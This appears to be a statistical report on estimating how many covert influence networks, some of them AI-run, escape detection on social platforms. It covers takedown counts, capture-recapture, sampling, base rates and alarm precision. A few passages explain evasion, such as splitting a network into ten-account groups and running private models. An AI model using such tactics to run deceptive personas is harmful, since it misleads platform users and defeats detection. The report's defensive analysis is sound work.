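The report gives two figures for the engagement remaining on TikTok, one in a table and the other in the text. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed almost all the accounts but left most of their likes and comments in place.

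On average, 50.4% of the accounts had disappeared, compared with 13% in the 2024 test and 20% in 2021. This average gives every platform equal weight, so it is not the share of all 30,011 accounts. Still, it is the best direct evidence that platforms have become better at removing commercial bots.

It is also closer to a true rate than any figure in a takedown report, because the researchers listed the accounts before they knew which ones would survive. But the list included only accounts that had lasted long enough to deliver an order, so it left out any that a platform had blocked earlier. Some sellers may also have deleted accounts themselves. Above all, these accounts are used to sell engagement to many customers and mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, so they behave differently from a persona that spends months building trust.

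The purchases also revealed failures to act. After five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Five days later, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of those reported to it, X 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte may have removed so few partly because they had already caught the accounts that were easiest to recognise. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the posts, it removed the fake activity from those but left similar activity on the posts they had not mentioned.

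Most of the researchers' own 28 accounts were still up after two months. Bluesky had removed all four on its service and X had removed two of its four, and the researchers mention no other removals. They also built a system that wrote posts, made images and videos, and published them on every platform without human help. This shows that operators can automate a persona's posting cheaply, but not how long such a persona would last.

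### Why the results do not carry over to other networks

Small tests on X have produced detection rates from 0% to 100%:

| Accounts planted on X | Number | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame's "test" bot | 1 | 0 |
| NATO StratCom COE's accounts that received bought engagement | 4 | 2 |
| Dummy accounts without a profile description | 16 | 16 |

The dummy accounts come from *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), a study of whether AI models can guess facts about social media users. X suspended every account without a description, but the researchers were able to study 27 others. They did not set out to test detection, and something other than the missing descriptions may have led to the suspensions.

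A platform's overall detection rate is an average over every kind of fake account:

*D* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *s*₁ is the share of fake accounts of the first kind, and *d*₁ is the detection rate for that kind. Suppose a platform catches 90% of crude new accounts but only 10% of older accounts with convincing personas. If 80% of the fake accounts are crude, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If only 20% are crude, the overall rate is 26%. A researcher who planted only crude accounts would measure 90% in both cases. To correct the figure, the researcher would need to know how common each kind is, including the convincing personas that nobody has found.

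The detection rate for networks also can't be inferred from the rate for accounts. If a platform caught 5% of accounts, each independently, it would still have an 83% chance of catching at least one member of a 34-account network (1 − 0.95³⁴). Whether it then found the rest would depend on its ability to connect them. Reddit caught 21 of the Zurich operation's accounts but never discovered the operation.

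Planting more test accounts reduces the margin of error but does not make the accounts more typical of influence operations. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) deployed 1,120 accounts run by language models on X for 24 days in November 2024. The accounts chose which posts to like and whom to follow, and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts. They never posted, to limit their effect on real users. Because influence operations have to post, even a complete record of which accounts X suspended would show only how well X detects accounts that read, like and follow.

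## Estimating how many networks are never found

A takedown count depends on two quantities:

networks found = networks that exist × detection rate

Tests with planted accounts have not produced a detection rate that carries over to influence networks, so the detection rate and the total number of networks are both unknown. Suppose a platform reports 20 takedowns in a year. It may have found 80% of 25 networks and missed 5, or found 5% of 400 and missed 380. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because the same data fit very different totals. Another year's count doesn't solve it, since the detection rate and the total may both have changed.

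*Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (Cheng, Eck and Crawford, 2019) reviews methods for counting things that researchers cannot list, such as drug users in a city or terrorist plots. If researchers know the detection rate, they can divide the number of things they found by it to get an estimate that is right on average. If they don't know the rate, the estimates can be unstable or even negative. Researchers then usually start from an assumption about the likely rate, which partly determines their answer.

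Even when the detection rate is known, a low rate makes the estimate of total networks imprecise. If there were 400 networks and the detection rate was 5%, the number detected would usually vary by chance between 12 and 28. Dividing those counts by 5% would give estimates from 240 to 560.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake can catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and its basic formula is:

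*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches, *m* is the number of fish in both, and *N* is the estimated total.

Takedown reports can serve as the catches. In an invented example, a platform lists 40 networks, an AI company lists 30, and 12 are on both lists. The platform therefore found 12 of the AI company's 30 networks, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all networks, there are 100 in total (40 ÷ 0.4). The two lists contain 58 different networks, which leaves 42 that neither has found.

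Even under ideal conditions, this estimate is rough. If there really were 100 networks, the overlap would usually be between 8 and 16, which would give totals from 150 down to 75. The formula also tends to overestimate, especially when the overlap is small. Cheng and colleagues describe a correction by the statistician Chapman:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In the example it gives 97 instead of 100.

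A more serious problem is that the companies tip each other off about networks. Capture-recapture requires the lists to be independent, meaning that a network's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, and tips violate this requirement. If the platform learned of 6 of the 12 shared networks only from the AI company, those 6 are not evidence of how well the platform finds networks by itself, so an analyst should remove them from the platform's list. If the AI company also learned of 3 of the other 6 only from the platform, those 3 should come off the AI company's list.

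| How the analyst treats tips | Platform's list | AI company's list | Overlap | Estimated total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 42 |
| Removes 6 networks from the platform's list | 34 | 30 | 6 | 170 | 112 |
| Also removes 3 from the AI company's list | 34 | 27 | 3 | 306 | 248 |

The two companies have found 58 different networks in every row, but the estimated number of unseen networks rises almost sixfold. This correction can also make the estimated total too high, because the platform might have found some of the 6 removed networks a month later without any help. An outsider would need to know how each case began and what would have happened without the tip.

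### Applying the method to 2026

Meta gave the sizes of 18 CIB networks in its two 2026 reports, and OpenAI described nine influence operations between February and October. Two operations, the International Burke Institute and the Russian network in sub-Saharan Africa, are known to be on both lists. If the lists are independent, the estimated total is 18 × 9 / 2 = 81 networks, of which the companies would have found 25 and missed 56.

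But both overlaps came from tips. OpenAI told Meta about the Burke Institute, and Meta told OpenAI about the African network. Without those two networks, the lists contain 17 and 8 networks and share none, so the formula divides by zero.

Researchers often use Chapman's version when there is no overlap (Khan, Lee and Dombrowski, 2017, *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size with Anonymity Using Respondent-Driven Capture-Recapture*). It gives 161 here, but the number means very little. Two independent lists of these sizes would have no overlap about 5% of the time if only 58 networks existed, 87% of the time if 1,000 existed, and about 99% of the time if 10,000 existed. Under ideal conditions, the lack of overlap would therefore be evidence against a very small total, but it would not set an upper limit.

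Some operations in OpenAI's reports worked mainly on X, Telegram or news websites, where Meta could not have removed them, and some of Meta's networks may never have used ChatGPT. Overlap is less likely when two companies watch different populations, so an analyst could misread a small overlap as a sign of many unseen networks.

Google's bulletins do not fill the gap because they omit account names, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether an entry describes a network that Meta also removed. When the connection is clear, it is often because Google says the lead came from Meta.

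### Networks that are harder to catch

Capture-recapture also works best when every network is equally likely to be on a list. Khan and colleagues point out that this seldom holds for official records of hidden populations, since drug users who are arrested or admitted to hospital are not a random sample of all drug users. The networks in takedown reports are not a random sample either.

Suppose there are 50 crude networks and 50 careful ones. Each company's list contains 35 networks, but the companies may find the same kind easy or different kinds:

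| | Both find crude networks easier | Each finds a different kind easier |
|---|---|---|
| Platform finds | 60% of crude, 10% of careful | 60% of crude, 10% of careful |
| AI company finds | 60% of crude, 10% of careful | 10% of crude, 60% of careful |
| Expected overlap | 18.5 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 66 | 204 |
| Actual total | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, the analyst would conclude that the companies had missed about 15 networks, when they had missed about 48. In the second, the estimate would be twice the true total. It isn't clear which case is more realistic. An operator who is careless with logins may well be careless with prompts too, which would make the first case more likely. But platforms and AI companies rely on different evidence, so a network could easily hide from one and not the other.

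Some networks cannot appear on an AI company's list because their operators run open-weight models on their own computers. This biases the estimate only if the platform finds these networks at a different rate from those that use hosted models. Suppose 100 networks use a hosted model and another 100 run their own. If the platform finds 40% of both kinds, it lists 80 networks. The AI company lists 30, of which 12 are also on the platform's list, and the formula gives 80 × 30 / 12 = 200, the correct total.

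If the platform cannot find the private ones either, the lists go back to 40 and 30 with an overlap of 12, and the estimate is 100. That estimate omits half the networks, and the figures are the same as if those networks did not exist. An AI-run network with a private model and well-separated accounts is most likely to escape both companies, so this method may fail for the networks that worry researchers most.

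### Deciding when two networks are the same

An analyst also has to recognise when two reports describe the same network. In the original example, three false matches would raise the overlap from 12 to 15 and lower the estimated total to 80. Three missed matches would reduce the overlap to 9 and raise the estimate to 133.

Influence networks are unusually hard to match across lists because their boundaries change. Meta reports that the actors behind Doppelganger kept their high-volume ad campaign going while branching out into a series of smaller campaigns that use different tactics. One company could list these as a single operation while another lists four. The simple formula also assumes a closed population, meaning one that neither gains nor loses members between the two catches. That assumption fails if, for example, a network shuts down in January and the second list covers only networks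 active in June.

Two companies could compare account details in coded form without revealing their evidence to each other. Khan and colleagues studied a method that health researchers used to match drug users and others without recording their names. Interviewers recorded only whether each of the last few digits of a person's phone number was odd or even, and whether it was 0–4 or 5–9. Different people can end up with the same code, so researchers must estimate how many matches are false.

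Four digits allow at most 256 codes, so comparing a list of 40 with a list of 30 would produce four or five false matches by chance, enough to cut the estimate from 100 to about 72. Much longer codes would largely remove this error, but companies would still have to agree on how many shared accounts make two clusters the same network.

### How often each network turns up

A single list can help estimate how many items it omits if it records how many times people independently reported each one. Snapchat users can report people who harass or offend them, but many don't. In *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*, Pihur (2022), who worked for Snapchat's parent company, tried to estimate how many offenders nobody reports.

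Snapchat knows how many offenders received one report, two reports and so on, but not how many received none. Pihur assumed that most offenders have few targets while a small number have very many, a pattern called a power law. He also assumed that each target reports the offender with some average probability. He then found the values that best fit the observed reports and used them to calculate the share of offenders with none. If that share were 80%, 1,000 reported offenders would imply 5,000 in all.

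In simulations, the estimates were usually close to the truth, though they varied a lot when only 1% of targets reported. The paper gives no estimate for the real Snapchat. It also describes the problem as "essentially ill-defined" without assumptions about how many targets offenders have, because different patterns of unseen offenders can produce the same reports.

Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler model, which assumes that the number of sightings follows a Poisson distribution with the same average for every item. This model implies that:

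items never seen = (items seen once)² / (2 × items seen twice)

Suppose 60 networks had one independent discoverer each and 12 had two. The formula would give an estimate of 60² / (2 × 12) = 150 undiscovered networks. If only 6 had two discoverers, the estimate would be 300.

The takedown record is poorly suited to this calculation. Companies often don't say who discovered a network, and tips make some discoveries look independent when they are not. A successful takedown also prevents later discoveries on the same platform, so a network that would have led to five separate investigations may have only one on record.

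### Using the time before removal

Dates allow a different estimate, of how many networks are active at once:

live networks = networks started per year × average years each stays active

The number of networks live at any moment can be estimated with a version of Little's law, which engineers use for queues. If operators start 20 networks a year and each lasts 1.5 years before the platform finds it, about 30 are live at once.

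This counts only the networks that the platform eventually finds. If operators also started 20 networks a year that nobody ever discovered, and ran each for three years, another 60 networks would be live, but the takedown count and the published delays would not change.

Meta's 2026 reports disclosed about six networks a quarter, or 24 a year. Start dates are available for four of the six networks in the March report, and those four lasted an average of 10 to 18 months. If those lifespans were typical and the rate was steady, a rough estimate is that, at any given time, 20 to 36 networks were live that Meta would later find. Excluding one Iranian network that lasted for years lowers the range to between 5 and 16.

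The published delays may also understate how long platforms take to find networks. A network that started in 2025 and takes four years to find won't appear in takedown reports until 2029, while one that took two months is already in them. If the number of new networks is growing, recent takedowns will include a disproportionate share of networks that were found quickly.

Researchers who study terrorism have used a related method to estimate the number of undetected plots, as Cheng and colleagues explain. They treat every plot as hidden until its members carry it out, and assume that each has the same chance of surfacing in any given month. The share that surfaces within time *T* is then:

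1 − e^(−*λT*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which plots surface. With an average wait of 1.5 years, *λ* is 1/1.5 per year, and about 49% of plots surface within the first year. If 20 surfaced in that time, there were probably about 41 at the start, leaving 21 hidden. If *λ* is already known, knowing the exact dates as well as the number of plots that surfaced doesn't improve the estimate.

The comparison with fake networks fails at the end of the process, because a terrorist attack becomes public, whereas a persona network can finish its campaign and close its accounts without anyone noticing. Researchers also do not know *λ* for networks, because they can measure the wait only for networks that someone found.

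### Drawing a random sample

A random sample avoids the circularity because nobody has to suspect an account before sampling it. Meta already uses sampling to estimate the *prevalence* of harmful posts, meaning the share of what people see that breaks its rules. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) explains that the company samples views of content and labels the violations. A post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to its views, so the estimate reflects what users encounter, including posts that nobody detected or reported.

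Meta estimates the prevalence of fake accounts, which *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Facebook, 2019) defines as the share of monthly active users that are active fake accounts. The number of accounts removed is a different measure because it includes many that never became active users. Neither figure includes blocked attempts to create fake accounts, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

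The figures for 2025 come from two reports under the EU's disinformation code, the later of which is Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026):

| Quarter | Fake accounts Facebook acted against | Estimated prevalence | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1 billion | 3% | Monthly active users |
| Q2 2025 | 687 million | 4% | Monthly active users |
| Q3 2025 | 692 million | 4% | Daily active people |
| Q4 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5% | Daily active people |

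Removals and prevalence moved in opposite directions between the first and second quarters and in the same direction between the third and fourth, so a fall in removals does not mean that fewer fake accounts remain. The change from monthly users to daily people also makes the two halves of the year hard to compare.

At the end of 2025, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about one in twenty of Facebook's daily active people. Most of them probably had nothing to do with covert influence. Meta's definition includes personal profiles that represent a business or a pet, and many of the others belong to spammers who want money.

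Influence networks make up a tiny part of what Meta removes. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee in May that the six networks in its March report had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts. That makes 2,353 assets, although the sizes in the March report add up to only 1,544. Even the higher total is about two assets for every million fake accounts Facebook acted against in the same quarter. The number of accounts in influence networks could double or halve without changing the 5% figure.

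### What an empty sample can rule out

To measure something this rare, researchers would need a sample designed for it. Suppose they draw *n* accounts at random, examine each one and find no members of influence networks. If the true share is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

If researchers checked a random sample of 10,000 accounts and found none that belonged to an AI-run persona network, they could be 95% confident that such accounts made up less than 0.03% of the total. On a platform with a billion accounts, there could still be up to 300,000 of them, in a single network or in 6,000 networks of 50 accounts each.

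The bound assumes that the reviewers recognise every target they see. If they recognise only a share *d*, it becomes 3 / (*nd*). The bound is 0.06% if they recognise half the targets, and 0.6%, or 6 million accounts, if they recognise 5%. If they recognise none, a sample of any size gives no bound.

This is a much bigger problem for influence networks than for nudity, which a reviewer can usually judge from the picture alone. A well-made persona can look genuine on its own, so reviewers would need login and device data for each sampled account, and time to investigate its contacts.

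Changes in labelling can alter a published estimate even for simpler material. Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. It attributed the increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked, not to more nudity. Meta also planned to use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports, which could shift the figures again. Software errors can also affect estimates. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), a faulty query made the company slightly overestimate fake-account prevalence in the first quarter of 2024.

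On a platform with a billion accounts, even perfect reviewers would have to examine about 10 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 300-account network. Sampling is more practical within a single discussion. If 20,000 accounts are arguing about an election and a careful review of 3,000 finds no fakes, probably no more than about 20 of the 20,000 are fakes that the reviewers could recognise.

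### Multiplying a confirmed count

Researchers can also combine a count of confirmed cases with a sample. *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for hacked business accounts at Microsoft. The company could not review every suspicious account by hand, and victims often changed their passwords without telling anyone.

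The method, called the *benchmark multiplier*, divides the number of confirmed cases by the share of all cases they represent. Among accounts without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, specialists confirmed 15,195 compromises between April and September 2022. Meyer and colleagues estimated from a random sample that these were about 0.2% of all compromises in this group, which implies about 7.1 million compromised accounts.

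| Accounts | Confirmed compromises | Estimated compromises | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without multifactor authentication | 15,195 | 7,085,925 | 466 |
| With multifactor authentication | 1,525 | 59,414 | 39 |

Among confirmed cases, compromises were about 10 times as common without the extra protection as with it, but the estimated ratio was 119 to 1. Confirmed counts could be misleading in the same way for AI-run networks. If a platform confirms 20 human-run networks and 2 AI-run ones, but finds half of the human-run networks and only one in forty of the AI-run ones, there are actually 40 human-run networks and 80 AI-run ones. The confirmed counts would make AI-run networks look rare even though they were the majority.

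The multiplier is only as reliable as the sample used to calculate it, and someone must be able to recognise the unconfirmed cases in that sample. The Microsoft paper gives little detail about how the team did this. For influence networks, a seized server or a leaked list of accounts could help if it recorded which accounts the platform had already removed. But it would cover only the operators whose records were seized or leaked, and they may be less careful than others.

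### Correcting the share that a detector flags

Running an automated detector on every account would avoid the need for a sample. Its flags include innocent accounts and miss some fake ones, but an analyst can correct for both if the error rates are known. Fake accounts contribute flags at the detection rate and innocent accounts at the false-positive rate, so:

flagged share = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

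Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. It works well when the condition is common, but becomes extremely sensitive when it is rare. Suppose a detector examines a million accounts, flags 10,890 of them (1.089%) and has a detection rate of 90%. The answer then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

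| False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Fake accounts per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32% | about 3,240 |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1.1% | −0.01% | Impossible |

Lowering the false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points more than triples the estimate, and a rate of 1.1% gives a negative number of fake accounts. The detection rate matters less. With a false-positive rate of 1%, halving the detection rate from 90% to 45% would roughly double the estimated prevalence, to 0.2%.

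To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.02 percentage points, researchers would need to test the detector on about a million accounts known to be innocent. The rate would also have to be the same for the accounts they wanted to study. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram test, the rate varied from zero to 27% between political groups for a single campaign, so a rate measured in one community could give an absurd result when applied to another.

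The formula requires a particular detector's false-positive rate, and the accuracy figures that platforms publish cannot replace it. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the company's global enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of the year, but a detector's false-positive rate can't be calculated from precision alone.

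### Profiles with AI-generated faces

Researchers have had more success with the narrower task of finding profile pictures made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image model that tended to put the eyes in almost the same place in every picture. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) looked for this eye placement in a random sample of active Twitter users and had people check the results, which reduced the false alarms.

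"Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces" estimates that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active Twitter profiles used faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), or around 10,000 accounts on a typical day. The estimate measures prevalence because it is based on a random sample of active accounts rather than on accounts Twitter had removed. It covers only GAN faces, which the method detects partly by their consistent eye position. Newer image models do not necessarily put the eyes in a fixed position, and an operator can crop or edit a face to move them. A generated face also does not show that AI runs the account or that the account belongs to a network.

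### What the public data permit

Public data can be used to estimate how common fake accounts of all kinds are on Facebook, by Meta's broad definition, and the minimum share of Twitter profiles that once used GAN faces. They also allow a rough guess, based on very few start dates, at how many networks were live before Meta found them. None of these figures can be converted into a total number of covert networks, and there is no sound basis for estimating what share of that total is run by AI.

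The companies could make a capture-recapture estimate possible without disclosing how they detect accounts. They would need to state whether each case began with a tip and from whom, give the date of the network's earliest known asset, and agree on how to match networks across reports. The estimate would still leave out any network that none of them can detect. To learn about those, a platform would have to draw a random sample of all its accounts and give investigators its private data on each one.

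## What low base rates mean for monitoring

Nobody knows how many AI-run networks exist, but anyone monitoring for them still has to decide how to respond to each alarm. How far they can trust an alarm depends on the base rate as well as the detector's quality. When these networks are rare, most of the accounts flagged by even a good detector are innocent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a platform has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to covert networks, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 900 of the covert accounts and 9,990 of the 999,000 others. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts are covert, a precision of about 8%.

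Bayes' rule gives the same result for any base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Another version of the rule uses odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × *d* / *f*

Before the alarm, the odds that an account is a target are 1 to 999. The alarm is strong evidence and multiplies those odds by 90 (0.9 / 0.01), but they are still only about 1 to 11.

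Raising the detection rate barely improves precision, which would reach only about 9% even if the detector caught all 1,000 targets. With the same detection rate as now, precision would rise to 47% if the detector wrongly flagged only one innocent account in 1,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached the same conclusion about computer break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be 58%. But if it raised a false alarm on one innocent record in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%.

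False alarms also affect the people who respond to them. Axelsson cites research suggesting that most operators of power stations and other plants would stop trusting a system once half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this on computer security staff.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found a similar problem with Botometer. For three months, they scored 4,134 Twitter accounts daily, including those of American and German politicians and many openly labelled bots. They then weighted the data so that bots made up 15% of accounts, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter. At a cut-off that other researchers had used, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans in the test were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

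Those figures for the full dataset imply a false-positive rate of about 2.4%. At a base rate of 0.1% instead of 15%, Botometer's precision would have been below 1%. Its AUC of 0.85 would have stayed the same, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. A high AUC in a paper therefore does not show that most of a detector's alarms would be correct on a real platform.

Botometer's classification of an account could also change depending on the day. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots scored above the cut-off at some times and below it at others. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 and acknowledge that version 4 performed better overall, but they still recommend that researchers check flagged accounts by hand.

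A moderation system's error rate depends on whether mistakes are counted as a share of removals or of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of the company's removals at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items people posted, a much lower rate because it removed less than 1% of them in total. For every 100 billion posts, an error rate just under one in 1,000 would still mean almost 100 million wrongful removals.

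These figures cover individual pieces of content, such as posts, so they do not measure the error rate for removing accounts or networks. They can also change suddenly. Meta later reported that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### A second check with different evidence

The platform can improve precision by running a second check on the 10,890 flagged accounts. Suppose a check of their login data has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the detector's. It would confirm 720 of the 900 real targets and about 100 of the 9,990 innocent accounts, raising precision from 8% to about 88%.

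In exchange, the platform now misses 280 targets, because the detector missed 100 and the login check cleared another 180. If the platform instead ran both checks on every account and investigated any account that either one flagged, it would catch 980 targets but produce about 19,900 false alarms, for a precision of less than 5%.

The improvement to 88% depends on the two checks making different mistakes. People who use privacy software, for example, may look unusual to the detector and also have suspicious login data. The table shows what happens if the login check repeats some of the detector's false alarms. In every row, the login check still confirms 720 targets and would wrongly flag 1% of all innocent accounts.

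| Share of the detector's false alarms that the login check repeats | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 88% |
| 10% | 999 | 42% |
| 50% | 4,995 | 13% |
| 100% | 9,990 | 7% |

If the login check also flags every innocent account the detector flags, precision is even lower than with the detector alone, because the login check clears some real targets but no innocent accounts. The platform can't find this problem from the two checks' separate false-positive rates, so it has to run both on accounts it knows are innocent and count how often both flag the same account.

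In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how many web pages contained AI-written text. They considered using both an open detector, Open Pangram, and a commercial one from the same developer, Pangram 4. The two detectors' errors were so closely related that agreement between them added little evidence, so they did not treat Pangram 4 as an independent measurement.

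Different checks can also miss the same accounts. An operator who uses separate devices and gives each account its own voice may evade both a text detector and a login check. Adding more stages would not catch these accounts, because later stages examine only the accounts that the first one flags.

### Which base rate to use

Takedown counts are a poor source for the base rate in Bayes' rule because takedown reports count networks, while a detector classifies accounts. The networks in Meta's 2026 reports ranged from 10 assets to 1,263. Suppose a million accounts include ten covert networks, and every asset is an account. If each network has 10 accounts, the base rate is 0.01% and the detector's precision is below 1%. If each has 1,263, the base rate is 1.26% and precision is about 54%.

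The counts also leave out networks that nobody found. If a platform removed only 1,000 of its 10,000 target accounts, estimating the base rate from takedowns would make the detector's precision look like 8% when it was 48%. Investigators might then dismiss alarms that deserved attention and find fewer networks, which would make the base rate look even lower.

Timing adds another error, because a report totals the accounts removed over several months while a detector examines those active today. Even a single takedown can leave the base rate unclear. X's announcement about Chinese accounts could support two base rates for the data-centre campaign, one 1,000 times the other.

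Since the true base rate is unknown, monitors should calculate precision for a range of values. For the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the results are:

| Targets per million accounts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 91% |

An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong once targets make up about 1.1% of accounts. Improving the detector may be difficult, but a platform can search where targets are more common, such as among accounts that keep replying to one candidate or promoting one suspicious website. Targeted searches produce fewer false alarms for each network found. They also concentrate false alarms in the communities being watched and provide no information about the rest of the platform.

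### Why small networks escape

Weak evidence about individual accounts can become strong evidence about a group. Suppose 30% of a covert network's accounts log in through a hosting company, compared with 10% of genuine accounts. Such a login only triples the odds that a single account is covert. Among 100 accounts that all promote the same page, investigators would expect about 30 to log in this way if the group were a covert network and about 10 if it were genuine.

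In the next table, investigators flag a group only if the number of accounts with the sign would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 genuine groups.

| Accounts in the group | Accounts that must show the sign | Covert networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5% |
| 30 | 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 21 | 98% |

The same sign exposes nearly every network of 100 accounts but only one in 20 of those with 10. An operator who replaced one network of 100 accounts with ten separate networks of ten would therefore have about a 62% chance of keeping all ten, compared with a 2% chance of keeping the single large one. The operator would lose some reach, because the smaller networks could not support one another without revealing a connection, but language models would make it easier to give each one its own audience and subject.

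These figures assume that genuine accounts show the sign independently. Activists who coordinate openly may all use the same privacy service because they fear surveillance, so 30 such logins would reflect one shared habit. Investigators also have to recognise the group before they can test it. Axelsson described a similar difficulty in detecting computer intrusions, where the right amount of data to examine at once depends on the type of attack.

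### Why AI use is weak evidence

A network may use language models to write every post, but many ordinary people now write with them too. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 24% of American adults use chatbots daily. Openly labelled AI agents also post AI-written text without deceiving anyone.

Pangram, which sells AI-text detection, analysed 1,002,627 social media posts seen by people who had installed its browser extension and agreed to share their data, PPC Land reported. Among posts of 50 to 250 words, it classified 30% on LinkedIn, 9% on X and 3% on Reddit as fully AI-generated, according to The Decoder. For longer posts, the figures were 41% on LinkedIn, 29% on X and 13% on Reddit.

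Suppose one post in 1,000 comes from a covert network, and AI writes 90% of the network's posts. If Pangram's figures for shorter posts apply to ordinary users, an AI-written post has the following chance of coming from the network:

| Platform | Ordinary posts written by AI | How much AI authorship multiplies the odds | Chance that an AI-written post comes from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3% | 30 | 2.9% |
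| X | 9% | 10 | 1.0% |
| LinkedIn | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |

A more accurate text detector would not solve this. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media, for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, that the company wrongly flags about one human-written text in 10,000. But most of the people behind the innocent posts in the table did use AI, so the detector would be right about their text, and the mistake would be to treat AI authorship as a sign of deception.

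Pangram also found that people were more willing to let AI write for them in professional settings, under their real names, than on casual or anonymous platforms. AI-written text can therefore be more common among people who are open about their identity. Pangram's users chose to install an AI detector, so they may see different posts from everyone else. The figures also exclude posts under 50 words, the length many fake commenters typically write.

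Estimates for the wider web vary more. Visokay and colleagues estimated that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. Pew found that 10% of 10,000 pages from July showed significant signs of AI authorship (Fortune, 2026). Pew studied only English-language pages and did not correct its count of flagged pages for detector errors. The studies also set different thresholds for AI involvement, so both figures could be correct.

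If AI eventually writes 90% of ordinary posts as well, AI authorship will provide no evidence about whether a post comes from the network. Monitors can still look for other clues in the text, such as several accounts repeating one obscure invented claim, or a persona whose claimed home conflicts with its login locations. These give investigators better leads than a chatbot's style does.

### A workable monitoring system

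A platform could first screen all accounts with an automated test that needs little computing power, then check the flagged ones using a different kind of evidence. If the screen relies on posts, the second check should use logins, devices or account histories. Where possible, investigators should review the accounts that remain flagged in groups, because several weak signs across a network may together provide stronger evidence.

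A platform needs enough investigators to review the alarms it generates. If each account takes 15 minutes to review, the 10,890 accounts from the example would take about 2,700 hours. Five people each reviewing for 30 hours a week would need 18 weeks, by which time an election campaign could be over. The login check reduces the list to about 820 accounts, which the same team could review in a week and a half. A platform without enough staff for even that should raise its cut-offs and publish how many more targets it expects to miss.

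Removal needs stronger evidence than further investigation does. If *P* is the chance that an account is fake, *H* is the harm of removing a genuine user and *B* is the benefit of removing a fake one, then removal does more good than harm on average when:

*P* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If wrongful removal does nine times as much harm as removing a fake account does good, *P* has to exceed 90%. The 88% precision after two checks would fall just short, so the platform should not remove those accounts automatically.

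A platform can respond to a flagged account by waiting for more evidence, temporarily limiting the account's reach or asking the user to verify something. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for a similar choice in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. But a network can keep operating while the platform waits.

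Requests for proof of identity can also harm genuine users. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger verification but warn that millions of people lack formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and operators can hijack verified accounts.

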